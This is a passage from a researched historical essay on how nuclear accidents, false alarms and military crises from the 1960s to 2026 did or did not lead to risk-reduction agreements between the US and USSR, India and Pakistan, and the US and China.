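The crashes also influenced weapon design. In March 1968 Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic weapons, set numerical limits on the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion. The chance had to be below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident such as a fire or crash. Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the bombs' electrical systems, then developed safer arming mechanisms. But older weapons stayed in service into the 1980s because replacing them was expensive and military commanders had other priorities.

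### The accidents agreement of 1971

On 30 September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, usually called the accidents agreement. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. They also had to report unidentified objects detected by their warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if these could create such a risk. Each had to give notice before launching a missile beyond its own territory in the other's direction. They would send urgent messages over the hotline.

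There is little direct evidence that this agreement resulted from Palomares and Thule. The history in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* mentions neither crash. It traces the text to the SALT negotiations on long-range missiles, where early conversations revealed that both sides worried about accidental war. The delegations set up one working group on nuclear incidents and another on improving the hotline. On the day they signed the accidents agreement, the two governments also agreed to add a satellite link to the hotline. Soviet negotiators had a further motive, according to the memoirs of Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator. They were interested in joint action against a "provocative" attack by a third nuclear power, evidently China. The Americans refused, but the two sides could still agree on accidents.

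The National Security Council's *SALT Agreement on Measures to Prevent Accidental War* (1971) shows that in August 1971 the White House authorised its negotiators to conclude the agreement on accidental war without waiting for the rest of SALT. The hotline had similarly become possible in 1963, when both governments stopped tying it to general disarmament. The crashes had shown that accidents with nuclear weapons were a real possibility, but the agreement came more than three years after the Thule crash and depended on talks that the governments had opened for other reasons.

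The obligations were also modest. Each side promised to maintain and improve its own precautions "as it deems necessary", and neither could inspect the other's. Each had to notify the other only of incidents that might start a war, so a government that had lost a bomb could decide that it need not tell anyone. But the two governments followed up on the agreement. A US–Soviet commission that met regularly to review the SALT agreements also discussed this one, and in June 1985 the two sides signed a "common understanding" about it, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’*.

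### Collisions at sea

American and Soviet military aircraft and ships had been harassing each other since the end of the Second World War. Until about 1960, most of the serious incidents happened in the air, as American planes spied along the Soviet border and sometimes across it. By one estimate more than 200 American airmen died, yet no agreement followed. In *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, Redden and Saunders (2012) suggest this was because the Soviet Union had little ability to run similar missions near the United States, so rules protecting spy planes would mostly have protected American ones.

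In the 1960s the Soviet navy moved into distant waters and began to shadow American fleets. In the Sea of Japan on 10 May 1967, a Soviet destroyer tried repeatedly to get past the American destroyer *Walker* and approach an aircraft carrier. One observer counted fourteen passes within 100 yards before the ships scraped together. The *Walker* collided with a different Soviet destroyer the next day. Nobody appears to have been hurt. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, suggested that American captains might be told to use their weapons. Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the head of the Soviet navy, replied in a newspaper that it was easy to imagine what would happen if ships began shooting when they collided.

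The United States proposed talks in March 1968, but the Soviet government ignored the proposal for more than two years. On 9 November 1970 a Soviet destroyer cut in front of the British aircraft carrier *Ark Royal* in the Mediterranean to disrupt its flying, and the carrier hit it. Seven Soviet sailors went overboard and two died. Soviet officials agreed to talks the next day, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Shouldering Incident Reminiscent of Sea of Japan Bumpings* (2016). John Warner, the US navy secretary, and Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement at the Moscow summit in May 1972.

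The Soviet Union broke two years of silence one day after the collision, which is strong evidence that the collision affected the timing, though Soviet officials may already have been close to a decision. A deadly accident could have this effect because other conditions had changed. Redden and Saunders think fear of escalation mattered most. Soviet exercises in 1970 had brought large numbers of ships from both navies close together, and a fight between two of them could have drawn in the rest. During the negotiations, a Soviet interpreter said privately that his admirals worried about young captains who lacked the maturity or skill for such encounters. The Soviet navy was now running its own spying missions off American coasts, so both sides had ships to protect. Relations were also improving, which made any agreement easier.

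Under the rules, ships had to avoid collisions, stay out of the other fleet's formations and use recognised signals when manoeuvring nearby. They could not simulate attacks, shine lights at the other side's bridge or launch objects towards its ships. Pilots had to take care near the other side's ships and aircraft. Complaints went through the naval attachés in each capital, and the two navies met every year to review them, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The agreement did not limit the number or armament of ships. It also did not regulate submerged submarines, so an encounter like that of the submarine B-59 in 1962 remained possible.

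The yearly meetings probably did more than the rules to keep the agreement working. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) recounts that before the first meeting, in May 1973, the leader of the American delegation told his officers to forget about gathering intelligence and to accept that the Russians might sometimes be right. That meeting led to a protocol protecting civilian ships from simulated attacks. The delegates commanded or had commanded ships, so they could discuss a particular manoeuvre without first settling their governments' wider quarrel.

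Two hard tests came within a few years. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and in April 1980 the United States accused Soviet forces of breaking the rules around the landing ship *Harlan County* in the Barents Sea. American officials considered postponing that year's meeting. A Pentagon lawyer argued that the meeting existed to settle such complaints and that the Soviets might call a postponement a breach, and the delegation went to Moscow as planned. Winkler (2022) notes in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that the Americans turned down the lavish entertainment outside the capital, and that their hosts kept pointing out that it was not the Soviet navy that had invaded Afghanistan.

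The other test came in September 1983, when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing everyone aboard. Soviet ships then harassed American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. The US Navy protested under the agreement, and the harassment stopped. John Lehman, Ronald Reagan's navy secretary, was hostile to the Soviet navy, but he said in 1985 that incidents were far rarer than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Winkler quotes an American delegate who thought Soviet naval officers valued the agreement because it let them deal with the US Navy as equals, which set them apart from the rest of the Soviet armed forces. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* shows that eleven other NATO countries eventually signed similar agreements with Moscow.

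### Four false alarms

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post for nuclear war, without the president aboard. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly, found that none had detected a launch, and within about six minutes concluded that the alarm was false. Simulated attack data meant for training and testing had entered the live warning system.

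The press soon reported the story. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to President Jimmy Carter to express alarm that such an error was possible. The US government rejected the complaint, and no agreement followed. NORAD built a separate test centre for about $16 million so that nobody would need to run simulated attacks on the live computers again.

Seven months later the system failed in a different way. Early on 3 June 1980, screens at SAC and the Pentagon showed incoming missiles, but the numbers kept changing and differed between the two command posts. Bomber crews started their engines before officers established that the sensors had detected nothing. There was another false alarm on 6 June. Engineers traced both to a 46-cent computer chip. NORAD constantly tested its communication lines by sending messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number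 of missiles would go. The faulty chip sometimes replaced a zero with a two. NORAD changed the format of the test messages and added checks for transmission errors.

That October, a Senate report by Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater revealed that over eighteen months, American warning officers had held 3,703 routine conferences to evaluate possible threats and another 147 that were more serious. The existing safeguards had worked, in that people checked the sensors before acting, so Congress and the military treated the alarms mainly as faults in American equipment, which American engineers could repair without Soviet help. The 1971 agreement did not clearly apply, because it covered unidentified objects and interference, and a training scenario was neither. Relations also worsened sharply after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, which came six weeks after the first alarm.

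Hardly anyone knew about the Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at a satellite warning centre near Moscow, saw reports of five incoming American missiles. He reasoned that a real attack would be much larger and reported a malfunction. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits Petrov's judgement with preventing a possible retaliatory strike. His decision mattered, but his job was to report an attack, not to order a response, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported one.

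Soviet engineers revised the warning system. The government kept the false alarm secret until the 1990s, so the episode could not have put public pressure on either government or influenced American policy. Petrov received a reprimand for not keeping his log up to date during the alarm. He later said that rewarding him would have meant punishing the influential scientists who had designed the system.

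The fourth alarm came after the Cold War. On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from an island off Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators thought it might be a missile from an American submarine, and President Boris Yeltsin's aides activated the briefcase through which he could authorise a nuclear launch. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crews. Yeltsin told reporters about the briefcase the next day. Some analysts suspect he exaggerated the danger to distract from the unpopular war in Chechnya.

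This alarm exposed a problem that sharing information could reduce, particularly as Russia's warning satellites were deteriorating. In September 1998 Yeltsin and President Bill Clinton agreed to exchange early-warning data. Fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000 then gave officials a deadline, and Russian and American officers spent that New Year together at a temporary centre in Colorado Springs. In June 2000 Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed an agreement to open a permanent joint warning centre in Moscow.

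The centre never opened. Officials argued over taxes on American equipment and liability for accidents during construction, and then over larger questions such as missile defence. Later presidents promised to revive the project but did not. By 2000 the rocket scare was five years old, and the permanent centre needed lasting political interest on both sides, whereas the temporary one had needed only a few weeks of cooperation on American soil before a fixed deadline.

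### Scott Sagan on why organisations hide or misread near misses

The military made repairs after each alarm, but the political scientist Scott Sagan disputed that it was learning steadily from its mistakes. His book *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of American nuclear command based on declassified records and interviews, compared two theories about dangerous technology. According to high reliability theory, organisations can run hazardous systems safely if their leaders put safety first, build in backups, train people well and learn from errors. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed normal accidents theory, argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in some systems, because they have so many interacting parts that nobody can foresee every combination of failures, and the parts affect one another too quickly for people to intervene.

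The United States had never had an accidental nuclear explosion, which made nuclear weapons seem a good case for the optimists, but Sagan found many more close calls than the official record suggested. He also found evidence that backups could cause new dangers. The bomber that crashed at Thule was a backup for the base's missile-warning radar. SAC kept it above the base so that, if NORAD lost contact with the radar, the crew could report whether there had been an attack or only a technical fault. If the burning aircraft had hit the radar station and one of its bombs had exploded, NORAD would have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber, and sensors would have reported a nuclear blast, as they would in the opening minutes of a Soviet attack. Sagan found no sign that anyone conducting the reviews after the crash had considered this possibility.

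He gave several reasons why such organisations learn badly. The causes of a near miss are often ambiguous, so officers can read the incident as proof that the safeguards work. Commanders have careers and budgets to protect, and people who make mistakes have good reason not to report them. Secrecy stops one unit from learning what happened to another. Investigators also tend to blame an individual operator, which spares them from asking whether the system was badly designed.

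The 1979 alarm fits this account. It resembled one on 28 October 1962, when, as the Cuban crisis was ending, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile launched from Cuba towards Florida. They were running a test tape that simulated such an attack when a satellite appeared over the horizon. No explosion followed, and officers worked out the mistake. In 1979 simulated data again appeared on live screens, this time showing a full-scale attack. Officials at first publicly blamed an operator for loading the wrong tape, but investigators could not establish exactly how the data had moved from the test system to the live one.

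Sagan's critics, including the political scientist Todd La Porte, replied that high reliability researchers had never promised perfection and that the system had caught every false alarm. The record doesn't show how much of that success was luck. But Sagan's argument helps explain why the false alarms led to repairs but so few institutions. An outside inspectorate, or a duty to report false alarms to the other superpower, would have exposed failures that each military preferred to handle itself.

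### Able Archer and the war scare of 1983

Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were very bad in the autumn of 1983. Reagan had called the Soviet Union an evil empire in March and announced a plan for missile defence two weeks later. Soviet forces had shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in September. The United States was about to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet leaders feared that these could reach Moscow within minutes and kill them before they could respond. Since 1981 Soviet intelligence officers abroad had been looking for signs of preparation for a surprise attack, in an operation known as RYaN.

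In early November NATO staff held Able Archer, a yearly exercise in which headquarters practised the procedures for moving from conventional to nuclear war. NATO planned no attack, but some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert and prepared to load nuclear weapons. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, then the senior intelligence officer of the US Air Force in Europe, saw reports of unusual activity and advised against raising the American alert level in response. Brookings presents his advice as a shrewd reading of Soviet fears.

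In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reviewed the evidence on the war scare in a secret report, which became public only in 2015. The board concluded that the United States might unknowingly have put its relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger. It found that the officers in Europe had made the right decision by instinct, because nobody had told them that Soviet leaders might really fear an attack. It also criticised two 1984 intelligence estimates that had dismissed Soviet alarm largely as propaganda.

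Several historians, most prominently Beth Fischer in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), have argued that the scare changed Reagan. On 18 November 1983, a week after the exercise, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Americans should assure them nobody intended to attack. On 16 January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech about the common interests of ordinary Russians and Americans. In his memoirs he recalled being surprised to learn that many Soviet leaders were genuinely afraid of the United States. Oleg Gordievsky, a Soviet intelligence officer in London who secretly worked for the British, had reported the alarm in Moscow, and the British passed his information to Washington.

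The diary is good evidence of what Reagan thought, since he was not writing to persuade Congress. But the entry does not mention Able Archer, and fuller intelligence about Soviet reactions reached the White House only in the following months. Reagan also had other reasons to think about nuclear war that autumn. In October he watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote that it left him greatly depressed. Officials then briefed him on the American nuclear war plan. He was already interested in talks before Able Archer. He had met the Soviet ambassador privately in February 1983, and Jack Matlock, his adviser on Soviet affairs, has said that the change of tone was under way before the exercise.

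Simon Miles, a historian at Duke University, disputes that there was a war scare. For *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), he used the archives of the Soviet Union's former allies in Eastern Europe, whose governments would have had to prepare for any war in Europe. He found no sign that Soviet leaders thought Able Archer was cover for an attack. Warsaw Pact intelligence officers knew the exercise from previous years and followed it closely. Operation RYaN was still being set up, and its reports reflected what its officers had been ordered to look for more than what the West intended. Miles argues that later writers based their accounts of a near-catastrophe on Gordievsky's testimony and a few ambiguous military movements.

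The two accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. Miles's evidence makes it unlikely that the Soviet leadership was close to ordering a strike. It is weaker evidence against an alert of Soviet air units, because Moscow might have alerted its own forces without telling its allies. American documents released since his article describe the air units' preparations in more detail. Soviet commanders may have taken serious precautions against an attack they thought improbable, and a similar American alert could still have made the situation dangerous. Reagan's policy depended more on what he believed about Soviet fears than on whether the reports were right.

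### The risk reduction centres

On 15 September 1987 the superpowers agreed to open a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital. The *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* aims to reduce the risk that misinterpretation, miscalculation or accident would start a nuclear war. Officials below the level of heads of government use the centres to exchange notifications, such as notices of missile launches. The centres supplement the hotline by handling routine traffic every day.

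The proposal was older than the events of 1983, though the wording might seem to describe their lessons. Senator Henry Jackson suggested a joint crisis centre in 1982, and Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner developed the idea in a working group over the following year. Warner had signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement as navy secretary. Nunn had become concerned after asking SAC whether it could tell who was responsible for a nuclear attack by a third country or a terrorist group. Miller recounts that the negotiation expert William Ury proposed a more ambitious version in 1985, with permanent staffs in both capitals who would watch events together day and night.

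The Reagan administration at first preferred to improve the hotline, and in July 1984 the two governments agreed to add facsimile machines so that leaders could send maps and documents. Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, took up the centres at their first summit in November 1985. Able Archer may have made Reagan more receptive, but the senators and Soviet negotiators saw the value of the idea without it, and the administration did not adopt the idea in the months when the scare was freshest. The centres that the two governments finally built were also narrower than Ury's plan, since their staffs passed messages to each other but did not manage crises together.

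A 1986 agreement addressed the danger of Able Archer more directly. In Stockholm, 35 states promised to give each other at least 42 days' notice of large military exercises in Europe and to allow inspections. But governments had settled the conference's purpose in early September 1983, two months before Able Archer. The Stockholm rules also dealt mainly with troops in the field, so they might not have covered an exercise run by headquarters staff.

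### The INF Treaty

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles to comply. Its inspection rules went far beyond those of earlier agreements. Gorbachev allowed American inspectors to live outside a Soviet missile factory, whereas Khrushchev had refused even one inspection a year in 1963.

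As with the test ban, the central proposal came before the scare. In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the planned American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union dismantled its own intermediate-range missiles. Brezhnev rejected this "zero option", which would have required him to give up missiles already in place in return for ones not yet deployed. Talks continued until 23 November 1983, less than two weeks after Able Archer, when the Soviet delegation walked out because the West German parliament had approved deploying the Pershings. Fear of war therefore had no obvious immediate effect on Soviet leaders' willingness to agree to a treaty.

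Negotiations resumed in March 1985, the month Gorbachev came to power. He inherited a stagnant economy that spent a very large share of its output on the military, and Soviet export earnings depended on oil prices, which fell steeply over the next year. He wanted better relations with the West so he could concentrate on reform at home. Destroying intermediate-range missiles would not save much money, but it could lead to larger cuts. In February 1987 he dropped his demand that any agreement on these missiles also restrict Reagan's missile defence programme. Once again, one side made an agreement possible by separating it from a larger package.

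Economic weakness is only part of the explanation, because earlier Soviet leaders had also faced economic trouble and had kept the missiles. Gorbachev's views, the advisers he promoted and the Pershings also mattered. He considered the Pershings a pistol held to his country's head, and the treaty removed them, although the Soviet Union had to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States. The same fear of a sudden strike on Moscow had made Able Archer alarming, and that fear would have existed without the exercise.

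The scare is more likely to have affected Reagan's side of the bargain. If he had believed that Soviet leaders were only pretending to be afraid, he might have been slower to trust Gorbachev, and some of his own officials opposed the treaty. Able Archer may therefore have helped prepare him to work with Gorbachev, who took office sixteen months later. But without the exercise, the two men would probably still have signed a treaty on similar terms at about the same time. If another leader of Brezhnev's generation had taken office in 1985, Reagan's change of mind alone would probably not have produced a treaty.

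## Have India and Pakistan, and the United States and China, built safeguards after their crises?

The evidence so far comes from one pair of rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union. Their forces met mostly at sea or in the air, and neither country claimed the other's territory. India and Pakistan share a long border, both claim Kashmir, and they have fought four wars since 1947. The United States and China have no common border, but American ships and aircraft patrol close to the Chinese coast, and the two could go to war over Taiwan. Both pairs have signed agreements similar to the US–Soviet ones, but have found that an agreement signed after one crisis may be of little use in the next.

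### Brasstacks and the lists of nuclear sites

In the winter of 1986–87 the Indian army held an exercise called Brasstacks, with hundreds of thousands of troops in the desert near Pakistan. Pakistani commanders feared that it was cover for an invasion and did not trust Indian assurances. They moved armoured forces to where they could strike into Indian Punjab, and in January India rushed troops to the border. On 4 February officials agreed to start pulling the armies back. The two armies' operations chiefs had had a telephone hotline since 1971, but it had not resolved the doubts about the exercise's purpose.

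Almost two years later, on 31 December 1988, the governments agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities and to exchange lists of them every January. Brasstacks probably wasn't the main reason, since the Indian prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, and Pakistan's military ruler, Zia-ul-Haq, had already announced the idea in December 1985. Pakistani leaders feared at the time that India would bomb their uranium enrichment plant, as Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. The governments signed the agreement weeks after Benazir Bhutto took office in Pakistan, when relations briefly warmed. They didn't agree to notify each other of large exercises like Brasstacks until April 1991, after another crisis, this one over Kashmir.

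India and Pakistan have kept up their yearly exchange of lists of nuclear installations. Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Annual exchange of lists of nuclear installations and facilities* (2026) dates the first exchange to 1 January 1992, and News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026) reports that the January 2026 exchange was the 35th in a row. The governments therefore exchanged lists even on 1 January 2002, when their armies were massing for a possible war. But the exchange requires little of them, since each government decides what to put on its list and neither can inspect the other's sites.

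### The Lahore memorandum and the measures of 2004 to 2007

India and then Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Nine months later their prime ministers met in Lahore, and officials signed a memorandum that borrowed heavily from the Cold War agreements. The two countries agreed to discuss their nuclear doctrines, give notice of ballistic missile tests, and tell each other at once about any accident that might cause fallout or start a nuclear war. They also agreed to review their hotlines and work towards an agreement on incidents at sea.

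While the prime ministers were meeting, Pakistani soldiers were already occupying heights on the Indian side of the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. India discovered them in May 1999, and the fighting around the town of Kargil lasted until July and killed more than a thousand soldiers. The Lahore memorandum did not help in this crisis because it dealt with accidents and misunderstandings, and the Pakistani army had crossed the line on purpose. Most of the memorandum's promises also needed further agreements before they could take effect. Pakistan agreed to withdraw after President Bill Clinton pressed its prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, in Washington.

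In December 2001 gunmen attacked the Indian parliament. India blamed groups based in Pakistan and mobilised about half a million troops, and the two armies faced each other for ten months. The standoff ended in October 2002 without a new agreement. The two sides began a ceasefire in Kashmir in November 2003 and held formal talks in 2004. In those talks they agreed to improve the military hotline and set up another between the heads of their foreign ministries. They signed an agreement to notify each other before missile tests in October 2005, and another on accidents involving nuclear weapons in February 2007.

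Both agreements carried out promises made at Lahore, so the ideas predated the standoff. The standoff may have convinced both governments that mobilising armies was too expensive and dangerous to repeat, but they acted only once relations had improved. The accidents agreement came almost nine years after the 1998 tests.

The next crisis came in November 2008, when Pakistani gunmen killed more than 160 people in Mumbai. India suspended the talks but did not attack. Despite years of work on hotlines, a hoaxer posing as the Indian foreign minister reportedly reached Pakistan's president on an ordinary telephone during the crisis and threatened war, and the Pakistani air force went on alert.

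### The missile of March 2022

On 9 March 2022 an Indian crew accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. The missile carried no warhead, and nobody died. India admitted the accident two days later, after Pakistan had announced it, and Pakistani officials complained that India had not warned them.

None of the agreements clearly covered the case. The 2005 agreement applies to planned tests of ballistic missiles and the 2007 agreement to accidents with nuclear weapons, but the BrahMos was a conventionally armed cruise missile. The governments could have closed this gap with a short amendment, but no new agreement followed. India dismissed three air force officers and turned down Pakistan's request for a joint inquiry. In 2022 relations were cold, nobody had died, and both governments had other concerns.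 The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 had also led to repairs but no agreement.

### Four days in May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India accused Pakistan of organising the attack, which Pakistan denied. On 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan. Over the next four days, according to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), India used cruise missiles against Pakistan for the first time, Pakistan fired conventional ballistic missiles at India for the first time, and both sides attacked with drones. Fewer than 200 people appear to have died. A ceasefire in Kashmir that had held since February 2021 collapsed immediately.

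Both governments used force deliberately, which limited what a hotline could do. For *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, McClafferty (2026) interviewed 30 Indian and Pakistani experts, former diplomats and former officers, and applied a distinction from a 2008 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Escalation is deliberate when a government knowingly crosses a threshold, inadvertent when it crosses one that only the other side considers important, and accidental when something happens that nobody intended. Better communication can reduce inadvertent and accidental escalation, but it does much less to prevent deliberate escalation, which McClafferty found was the main kind in May 2025.

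The two sides could still easily misunderstand each other. On the night of 7–8 May Pakistan apparently sent drones against Indian targets but publicly denied it. According to the Stimson Center account, many Pakistanis therefore saw India's response as a fresh attack rather than a reply. On the last night Indian missiles hit the Nur Khan airbase, little more than a kilometre from the offices of the organisation that plans Pakistan's nuclear operations. Former Indian officers told McClafferty that nuclear facilities were not the target, but Pakistani commanders could have seen the strike as an attempt to destroy their ability to order retaliation.

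The fighting stopped on 10 May after a call between the two military operations chiefs. The Week's *Hotline message sent to Pak DGMO highlighting violation of May 10 understanding* (2025) quotes the Indian chief, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, as saying they spoke at 15:35 and agreed to cease fire from 17:00. Within hours he complained of violations, but the ceasefire then largely held.

Accounts differ on how much the two sides used the hotline before that call. McClafferty reports that they used it throughout the crisis, though in earlier crises officers sometimes avoided it for fear of deception. The Independent, citing officials in both countries, reported that the commanders spoke on 10 May for the first time since the fighting began. Both could be true if junior officers were passing messages. Pakistan's military spokesman said that India had asked for a call after its first strikes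 and that Pakistan answered on 10 May, according to Arab News' *Indian military warns Pakistan against ceasefire violations*. India's former defence chief, Anil Chauhan, has since said that India kept Pakistan waiting for a ceasefire until India had achieved its military aims, according to Hindustan Times' *Pakistan asked for ceasefire, we kept them waiting* (2026). The hotline worked, but for three days at least one side did not want to talk about ending the fighting.

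American diplomats also pressed both sides to stop. On 8 May Vice President JD Vance called the conflict "none of our business", but the next day he phoned the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, after receiving alarming intelligence. Pakistan credits Washington with the ceasefire, while India insists that the two armies arranged it themselves. The hotline could not have produced a ceasefire until political leaders wanted one, and American pressure probably helped persuade them. The United States had also intervened in 1999 and 2002. But leaders who expect Washington to step in may take larger risks and feel less need to build their own safeguards.

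The agreement on nuclear facilities seems to have held, and some of McClafferty's interviewees thought it had helped keep strikes away from nuclear sites. One disputed case is Kirana Hills, where Pakistan is thought to have a nuclear storage site. The Indian Air Force denied hitting it, and the Stimson Center paper found very little evidence of a strike. But in August 2026 Chauhan blamed a strike there on a weapon's unpredictable performance, according to The Caravan's *A former chief of defence staff’s porous account of Operation Sindoor*. If the weapon did go astray, India may not have meant to break the agreement, but the agreement was supposed to make an accident at a nuclear site during a missile exchange less likely. Because the lists are confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether the agreement covered the site.

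### What remained between India and Pakistan in 2026

India and Pakistan suspended more arrangements during the crisis than they created. The day after the Pahalgam attack, India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, which divides the region's rivers and had survived every earlier crisis. Pakistan responded by suspending the Simla Agreement, the basis of relations since the war of 1971. Shaukat, a commentator on the region, considers the military hotline the only safeguard that held, but the two countries also kept exchanging lists of their nuclear sites.

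*Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* (Kimball and Liang, 2025) ranks the 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan as their worst since Kargil. The fighting ended in a ceasefire but had produced no new safeguard by June 2026. Crisis Group's *India-Pakistan* (2025) argued that the lack of a way to settle disputes had encouraged both governments to use increasing force, and urged them to open a discreet channel between senior political figures. *What's Driving India-Pakistan's Track-II Talks After Operation Sindoor* (Singh, 2026) reports that unofficial talks had resumed by June 2026, but India was still refusing to apply the Indus Waters Treaty. Outlook India's *What India's Post Op-Sindoor Strategy Means For Pakistan* (2026) describes India's government as relying on deterrence and having narrowed the subjects it will discuss.

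India and Pakistan also both claimed to have won, and leaders who remember a near-catastrophe as a success have little reason to build safeguards. American and Soviet leaders thought they had nearly lost control during the Cuban missile crisis, whereas many of the people McClafferty interviewed believed that India and Pakistan could fight a limited war and keep it limited. One interviewee expected the next confrontation to start at the level of violence reached on 10 May.

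### American and Chinese agreements, 1998 to 2014

American and Chinese forces had a tense encounter in the Yellow Sea in 1994, and in 1996 the United States sent two aircraft carriers towards Taiwan after China fired missiles into nearby waters. About two years later, during a period of better relations and presidential visits, the two countries signed two agreements. In January 1998 their defence ministers signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. In April the two countries signed an agreement to set up a leaders' hotline, which Miller notes took nearly three decades from the first American suggestions.

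In May 1999, soon after the leaders' link was set up, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The US government said the bombing was a mistake. Clinton tried to telephone President Jiang Zemin to apologise, but Jiang did not take his call for about a week.

On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on Hainan, where China held its 24 crew members for eleven days. American diplomats spent hours trying to reach senior Chinese officials. The maritime agreement did not help much. Unlike the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, it set no detailed rules for encounters and mainly provided for meetings. The two sides held a special meeting under it that September, but they did not sign an agreement for a telephone link between their defence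 ministries until February 2008. By then the link had as much to do with a general expansion of military contacts as with the collision.

In December 2013, a Chinese ship cut across the path of the American cruiser *Cowpens* in the South China Sea and forced it to stop. In April 2014, 21 Pacific navies, including those of the United States and China, adopted a code for unplanned encounters at sea. That November, the American and Chinese governments agreed on rules of behaviour for their own ships and on giving notice of major military activities. They added rules for aircraft in 2015. These rules are voluntary and do not stop a captain who wants to intimidate another ship. In September 2018, a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the American destroyer *Decatur*.

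### The balloon and the unanswered call

Phone calls between American and Chinese military leaders have sometimes worked. In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared an American attack in the last days of the presidential campaign. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, to assure him that no attack was coming, and called again in January 2021. Li took both calls. Some historians think Soviet leaders had a similar fear during NATO's Able Archer exercise in 1983, when nobody made such a call.

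In August 2022 China cancelled several military dialogues, including the maritime meetings, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States and that American officials said was spying. Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, the same day, but China refused. Its defence ministry said that by shooting the balloon down, the United States had failed to create a proper atmosphere for dialogue. Senior military talks resumed only after Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in November 2023.

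### Do hotlines encourage risk?

Chinese officials refuse to talk partly to express anger. If the Americans want contact between the militaries, withholding it is an easy way to punish them for arms sales to Taiwan or a politician's visit there. Chinese officers may also be unable to speak freely. The Communist Party's leadership controls the armed forces, and an officer who answers a call in the first hours of a crisis, before the leaders have settled on a position, risks his career.

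Chinese officials also object to such safeguards in principle, arguing that American ships and spy planes cause the danger by operating so near China, and that rules or hotlines that make those operations safer will encourage more of them. They have compared the safeguards to giving a seat belt to a speeding driver. Some add that uncertainty about how China might react is useful because it makes American commanders more careful.

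The argument is coherent, and a simple example shows when it would hold. Suppose there are 100 close encounters a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a serious clash. The expected number of clashes is 0.1 a year, or one every ten years. If a hotline halves the chance per encounter, it increases the expected number of clashes only if encounters more than double. With 150 encounters, the expected number would still fall to 0.075 a year.

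There is little sign of an effect that large. The US–Soviet agreement of 1972 protected the captains of both navies from the worst results of their own recklessness, yet the number of incidents fell. In October 2023 the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. China had suspended much of the military dialogue for about half of those two years. This doesn't prove that better communication would have reduced the interceptions, since bad relations could explain both the suspension and the interceptions. But the lack of communication doesn't seem to have made either side more careful.

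Evidence from South Asia partly supports the objection. McClafferty concludes that Indian and Pakistani leaders took greater conventional risks because they believed they could control escalation. But their confidence seems to have come mainly from nuclear deterrence rather than the hotline.

American officials value the links because they worry most about accidents. A pilot or captain can cause a collision in seconds, and commanders then need to find out whether the other side meant it. But rules for safe encounters mostly protect American patrols, because the United States operates near China much more than China operates near the United States. Redden and Saunders gave a similar reason for the lack of any US–Soviet agreement on spy planes in the 1950s. By that reasoning, China's interest in such rules should grow as its navy sails further from home.

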